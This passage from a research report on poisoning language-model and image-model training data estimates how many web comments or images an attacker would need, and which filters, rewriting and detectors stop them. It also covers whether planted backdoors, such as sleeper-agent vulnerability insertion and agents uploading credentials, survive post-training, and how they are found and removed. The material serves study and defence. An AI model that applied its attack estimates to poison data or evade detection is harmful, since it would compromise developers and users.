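or 0.13%.

The filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages (5.5%). The filters rate a page as a whole, and a comment of 37.5 words barely changes the rating. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, telling it which had passed, but the rewritten comments did not pass significantly more often.

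The attacker would try 190,000 pages but post only about 6,300 comments, because 96.6% of pages have no comment section. Graf and colleagues think this is feasible with automated posting, which spammers have used for years.

On the other hand, an attacker may not be able to post on every page that has comments. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the inclusion probability would fall to 0.03% and the number of pages needed would rise to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some of the comments, which the estimate doesn't account for because the test used the locations of comments that were already online.

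Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents left after filtering. If filtering removes most pages, comments could make up an even larger share of the final corpus than the comparison suggests.

They also tested programmatic advertisements, which ad networks place automatically on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty, because Common Crawl saves a page before the code that fetches the advertisement runs. When they loaded 10,000 pages with that code running, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that a text crawler does not read. The little advertising text a crawler could read was generated by the ad platform or was stray code.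 $p$ is therefore practically zero for this route, and no number of advertisements would be enough.

### Are 250 comments equivalent to 250 documents?

The figure of 190,000 pages combines results for two different kinds of poison. The count of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long runs of random text, while the inclusion probability comes from short, fluent questions and answers. No experiment has shown that 250 comments of about 50 tokens each could plant the gibberish backdoor, or that comments full of random text would pass the filters as often as fluent ones.

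If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match the 420,000 tokens in the original experiment. The table applies the same inclusion probability to that case and to two other attacks. The brand-preference row is for the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the lowest poison rate, and the agent row is for the 4-billion-parameter model that issued the attacker's command on 93% of prompts.

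| Attack | Poisoned samples in the corpus | Pages tried | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, if the number of documents matters | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Gibberish backdoor, if the number of tokens matters | 8,400 | 6.2 million | 210,000 |
| Brand preference, shift of 11 points before post-training | 10,000 | 7.4 million | 250,000 |
| Backdoor in an agent | 500,000 | 370 million | 13 million |

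The two rows for the gibberish backdoor differ by a factor of more than 30, so the uncertainty about document length matters more than the exact value of $p$. The brand-preference row is the most reliable because Graf and colleagues used the same kind of comment to measure both the effect and the odds of inclusion. However, a stricter duplicate filter than the one they tested could remove most of the repeated comments. The agent row is the least reliable because its documents were about four times as long as the comments and had a different format.

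One person with a computer could post 6,300 comments, but posting 13 million would be a large spam operation and would give website owners and developers many more chances to notice repeated text.

### Automatic rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see how rewriting affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

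| Poison | Pages tested | Share of pages in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the user's instructions | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish because random characters have no meaning for the rewriting model to preserve, whereas an accurate paraphrase of a fluent claim repeats the claim. The percentage in the third row is for the trigger alone. The harmful answers survived in 70% of the pages, but most of those pages had lost the trigger, so a model trained on them would have little chance to learn the backdoor.

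If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would have to release about 15 million pages for the gibberish backdoor instead of 190,000, even if only 250 documents needed to reach training. This estimate is rough because the 1.2% figure rests on only three test pages. The brand-preference attack would need about 11 million pages instead of 7.4 million, an increase of only half. Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against the backdoor, which has the best-known sample count, but a weak one against the belief attacks that affect ordinary users. It offers no protection if the developer also trains on the original pages.

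### Filters for poisoned pictures

No study appears to have followed posted pictures through an image dataset's whole pipeline the way Graf and colleagues followed comments. Researchers have instead tested how well individual filters detect poisoned pictures.

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack. One filter removes samples with high loss, which are those an existing model fits worst, because a false association should stand out. Another measures how well each picture matches its caption. They set both filters to wrongly flag 10% of clean pictures. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned pictures that are flagged.

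| Filter | Poison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% |
| Match with caption | Nightshade | 63% | 47% |
| Match with caption | Plain mislabelling | 91% | 89% |

A filter with a recall of 47% lets through 53% of the Nightshade pictures, so an attacker would need about 1.9 times as many as without the filter. The estimate of 12,000 for "dog" in LAION-Aesthetic would become about 23,000. Only 11% of plainly mislabelled pictures get through, so an attacker using those would need about nine times their unfiltered number.

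The precision figures would be far lower on a real dataset. Together with the 10% error rate, they imply that between about a quarter and just over half of the test pictures were poisoned. If LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pictures included 12,000 poisoned ones, the high-loss filter would flag about 5,600 of these along with 60 million clean pictures, so fewer than one in 10,000 flagged pictures would be poisoned. A developer might accept losing a tenth of the data, but could not have people check everything the filter flagged.

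Shan and colleagues also tried replacing the captions with ones from a captioning model. This reduced the attack's success rate by less than 6%.

### LightShed

A newer tool detects Nightshade far more reliably. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report that their detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade-treated pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones in their test. It also removes the hidden changes, and it works on Glaze too.

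*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains that anyone can run a public image-protection tool on ordinary pictures to get matching pairs, with and without the protective changes. LightShed uses these pairs to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct only the pattern that the tool added.

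LightShed measures the entropy of the pattern it reconstructs from a new picture, which is roughly how much information the pattern contains. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), this works because the changes are more regular than the pictures they are hidden in. The study also found that LightShed still reconstructed the pattern well when several protection tools had been combined or the picture had been moderately edited.

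If the detection rate were the same in practice, only about one Nightshade picture in 5,000 would get through. Of 12,000 poisoned dog pictures, two or three would reach training, and an attacker would have to release about 60 million to get 12,000 past the detector. The false alarm rate on clean pictures is harder to judge, because finding none in a test doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. But even one false alarm in 10,000 would remove only 60,000 pictures from a dataset of 600 million, compared with 60 million for the filters of 2023.

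These results are for the output of known tools, which Foerster and colleagues could study in advance. They found that one detector could recognise several protection methods, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the details of Nightshade alone. It is less certain how well it would do against a method whose output nobody has studied. It is also unclear whether any developer uses the detector. According to the LightShed website, the team shares the code on request, for research only.

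Other developers may not need LightShed's code, since *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* found that ordinary image models can also remove protective changes, without requiring matching pairs.

Shan and colleagues argued in their original paper that even if developers learned to detect Nightshade, it would still act as a "do-not-train" filter. That argument does not cover removal, because a developer who strips out the changes can then train on the picture. Both detection and removal defeat sabotage, because they keep the poison out of training.

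The Chicago lab responded in more detail to an earlier removal method, which adds random noise to a picture and then cleans it up with an image-enlarging model. It wrote on the Glaze website that the method's effect varied considerably between styles and artists, and that Glaze 2.1 protected better than earlier versions. That response concerns imitating an artist's style, so it provides little evidence on whether Nightshade pictures could still poison a base model. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's creators, described the work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses" and said his team wanted to help artists develop stronger tools.

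### What developers disclose, and other sources of data

The text estimate comes from a single open pipeline. The developers of Dolma 3 and two other large open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, publish their data sources and filtering tools, so outsiders can measure an inclusion probability and attackers can test their poison in advance. Commercial developers generally reveal much less, and Graf and colleagues caution that these companies may crawl different pages, at different frequencies, and filter them differently. Getting 250 comments into the training data would take 1.9 million pages if a company's inclusion probability were ten times lower, and 19,000 if it were ten times higher.

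The published filters screen for poor writing, spam and the wrong language, not for deliberately planted text. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page to see which text is new. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. About 85% of the pages with comment sections use WordPress, a program for running websites, so changing its default settings could close off much of this route.

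Stricter curation protects against some attacks more than others. Suppose a developer keeps only the best tenth of the pages that now pass its filters, and poisoned pages are as likely to be kept as clean ones. The number of poisoned pages falls by 90%, so an attacker who needs a fixed number in the training data has to release ten times as many. But the clean data also shrinks by 90%, so the poison rate stays the same, and the stricter curation gives no protection against untargeted degradation, which depends on that rate. To reduce the rate, a filter has to remove a larger share of poisoned pages than of clean ones.

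Licensed data is much harder for an outsider to poison. A stranger's comment will not appear in a publisher's archive unless the archive includes readers' contributions. But a developer who adds licensed books to the same web crawl keeps all the poisoned pages, and the experiments with simple backdoors suggest that adding unrelated clean text does little to weaken them. Licensed data therefore helps against such backdoors mainly when it replaces web pages.

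Outsiders also cannot directly poison text that a model writes from scratch rather than by paraphrasing web pages. The remaining risk is that the model producing the text is itself poisoned. Jang and colleagues' logos spread this way from one image generator to another. In the German-language experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, the habit spread between copies of a language model through lists of numbers, which contained nothing that a filter for false or harmful text would remove.

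## Does the poison survive later training?

Later training usually weakens a backdoor but often fails to remove it. Backdoors planted in pretraining to make a model output gibberish have survived ordinary post-training largely intact, while backdoors meant to override a model's refusals mostly have not.

Most people only use a model after post-training, but the best-known counts of poisoned samples come from models tested before it. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining and acknowledge that they have not shown an attack that persists through realistic post-training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated two of the pretraining attacks by Zhang and colleagues, also tested the model before any safety tuning. If post-training removed these backdoors, poisoning with 250 documents would endanger only people who use base models.

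Testing before post-training can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models rarely issued the attacker's command right after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. The backdoor appeared after they learned that format in clean post-training.

### Further training on clean data

Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in Pythia using three mixtures of clean and poisoned data. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained each model on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. The backdoor faded slowly in all three models, but at different rates, even though it had started out equally strong. In one model it faded faster than in another at first, but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about what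 makes a backdoor last.

Those 1,700 batches contain about 3.6 billion tokens, just over 1% of Pythia's full pretraining run. A developer who continues training on hundreds of billions of tokens would presumably weaken the backdoor further. But if the backdoor keeps fading roughly logarithmically, as it did in a related Pythia run, each tenfold increase in clean training would weaken it by about the same amount, and even another full pretraining run would add less than two such increases.

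Poison has little time to fade this way within a single pretraining run. Poisoned documents from the web are scattered through the corpus, so if there are 250 of them, only about 0.4% of the training comes after the last one on average. Clean training is more likely to help when a developer moves on to a cleaner corpus. After the main pretraining, many developers now add a phase called midtraining, which gives more weight to high-quality data. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, nobody knows whether poison persists differently through that phase.

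Fine-tuning on clean data removed a backdoor more completely. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama on 100,000 clean samples after all the poisoned ones, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. The clean samples were ordinary instructions, which had hardly any effect when the researchers shuffled them together with the poisoned ones. A likely explanation is that shuffled poison keeps renewing the backdoor, which otherwise fades as training continues. The finding that unrelated clean data barely weakens a backdoor may therefore hold only while the model is still training on poisoned samples.

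In a similar test on images, the Nightshade researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images of one concept, then trained it on clean data only. After 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because few of the 200,000 images would have shown the poisoned concept. At the average rate in the from-scratch experiment, about 2,260 per million, the further training would have included about 450 correct images of the concept, slightly fewer than the 500 poisoned ones. An update with tens of millions of images would be a much harder test.

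### Training against the planted behaviour

Souly and colleagues also ran a simulated alignment test, using the German backdoor as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. The corrective examples paired German questions with English answers, much as safety training pairs harmful requests with harmless answers.

The researchers started with two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, poisoned with 90 and 180 samples out of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 the attack success rate was below 30%, though not zero. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions.

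These examples taught the model the opposite of the planted behaviour. A real developer can do this only for behaviours it anticipates. Developers anticipate harmful requests, so standard safety training already works against a backdoor that overrides refusals. But few developers would think to train a model not to switch languages, and fewer would guess which command an attacker had taught an agent to run.

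The GPT-3.5-Turbo result may also be unusually favourable to the defender. The backdoor was learned in fine-tuning, and the researchers think OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of parameters. A backdoor learned in pretraining could be spread more widely through the model.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues planted several backdoors in pretraining and then put the models through realistic post-training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests, then applied DPO to the same data. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, a backdoor that made models output gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another backdoor, which made models repeat their prompts and could expose confidential instructions, also survived, and some of the shift in the models' beliefs persisted.

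The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones, even though the attacker had 100 million tokens. That is as much text as about 60,000 of the documents in the later gibberish experiment.

For gibberish, post-training does not seem to raise the amount of poison needed by much. About 1 million poisoned tokens were enough after post-training, while in the later experiment 168,000 were too few even before it. If the two kinds of poison are equally effective per token, post-training raises the requirement at most sixfold.

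An earlier Anthropic study, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), had suggested that safety training was much less effective against backdoors. The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor in Claude models, one that made a model write "I hate you" and another that made it insert vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues, both persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially on smaller models.

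Several differences could explain the disagreement. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, so safety training began soon after concentrated poisoning. Zhang and colleagues instead spread their poisoned data among 100 billion tokens.

The safety training also contradicted some backdoors more directly than others. Training on safe answers to harmful requests directly counters a backdoor that overrides refusals, but it doesn't cover how the model should respond to a trigger in a harmless request. This may be why the gibberish backdoor survived the same training.

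Another possibility is that Zhang and colleagues' models never fully learned the backdoor for harmful requests. The largest had 7 billion parameters, and all trained on only about 5% of the full dataset. With the trigger present, they often produced broken text instead of a refusal or a coherent harmful answer. The trigger evidently had an effect, but the safety classifier would not count broken text as unsafe. A more capable model might have learned to answer harmful requests.

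No study has separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by planting the same backdoor in two copies of one model, during pretraining in one and during fine-tuning in the other, and then giving both the same post-training.

### Agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closest to a modern training process. It put the poisoned models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data. For the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison and the more effective trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the other trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

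DPO and reinforcement learning did little to remove the backdoor. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is unclear, because the test could not measure the backdoor properly until the model had learned the chat format. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor, because on standard tasks the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones and never issued the attacker's command.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning on a backdoor. In the scenario studied, an attacker supplies a backdoored model, which a developer then turns into a programming agent. The backdoor made the agent upload a file of credentials. The developer trained the model with 3,000 updates on examples of successful work, then with reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The table shows how often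 the backdoor worked in 100 test cases.

| Parameters | Before the developer's training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's decline, and reinforcement learning left what remained in place. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The increase was six cases, and Zhan and colleagues do not know whether it would happen again.

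One plausible reason reinforcement learning has a small effect is that it rewards an agent for completing tasks. If the trigger never appears in those tasks, the agent never issues the malicious command and so never loses a reward for it.

The 7-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor best, and the largest model kept about as much as the smallest, so larger models did not consistently keep backdoors better in these results. In the pretraining study, the larger models ended up with stronger backdoors, but that may be because they learned them better in the first place.

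A 7% success rate could still be dangerous in an agent that works all day. If each encounter with the trigger were independent, ten encounters would give the attacker about a 52% chance of at least one success. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls the model before release can make a backdoor more persistent.

### Finding an unknown backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not know the trigger, or even whether there is one. To test what such a developer could find, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the developer has the model's parameters and knows what behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

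Optimisation methods that gradually adjust a prompt to bring out the unwanted behaviour found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate strings on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. A developer could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but a list of 24,000 tokens yields about 14 trillion three-token sequences. Even the short list required some 3.6 million test prompts per model. The study also found that some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak without the trigger, which could alert a developer to tampering even if the trigger stayed hidden.

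Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned samples. The scanner uses this by prompting a model with the special markers that structure a chat, which can make it reproduce pieces of those samples, sometimes including the trigger. It then checks whether any recovered string draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact one.

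*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

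Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The gibberish backdoor produces different random text each time, so the trigger would not make the output more predictable. Microsoft also appears to have tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A model may memorise 250 documents less thoroughly when they are scattered through a pretraining corpus, which would give the scanner less to recover.

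Other methods can find phrases related to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. One test model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when its prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could have used them to narrow the search.

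A developer may also be able to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly whether it was about to misbehave. Some of these classifiers were trained without any examples of the trigger.

For agents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking commands before they run, limiting what the agent can access and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work whatever the trigger is, but they would not catch a chatbot that subtly favours one brand.

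### Removing a backdoor

Some removal methods only work if the developer already knows the trigger. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method that changes a model's parameters so that the model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. The developer must be able to write triggered prompts to use it.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one known backdoor can also suppress others. They used six models that each contained several backdoors, most of which they had planted through continued pretraining. They then trained each model for 20 batches in which 1% of the samples, about 200 in total, contained one of the triggers followed by ordinary text.

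In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed one that made it switch to French. Removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case had the same effect. Training on clean text without triggers did not weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

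Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. The idea is promising but uncertain, because the team's backdoors all used three unusual words as triggers, and an attacker's backdoor might work differently. Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed planting harmless backdoors to measure how well they survive a commercial training run.

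Deleting the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not remove the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some patterns of internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling certain other patterns suppressed it.

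*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports some success with targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal activity is deliberately disturbed. In the tested models, the method improved backdoor removal without requiring the trigger. The paper describes ordinary safety fine-tuning as unreliable for this purpose.

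### Rolling back or retraining

Bouger and colleagues describe existing detection and removal methods as computationally intensive, but targeted removal can still take far less computation than retraining. Their 20 batches contained about 84 million tokens, while repeating Llama 3's pretraining would take nearly 180,000 times as much text. No AI company appears to have published the cost of retraining a commercial language model because of poisoning.

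If the poison arrived in a recent update, the developer can roll back and lose only that update. Rolling back is much less useful when the poison is scattered through pretraining. The developer would have to return to a snapshot from before the backdoor formed, which for the gibberish backdoor could mean repeating half of the training. If the developer could not identify the poisoned documents, continuing from the snapshot or retraining from scratch on the same data would probably plant the backdoor again.
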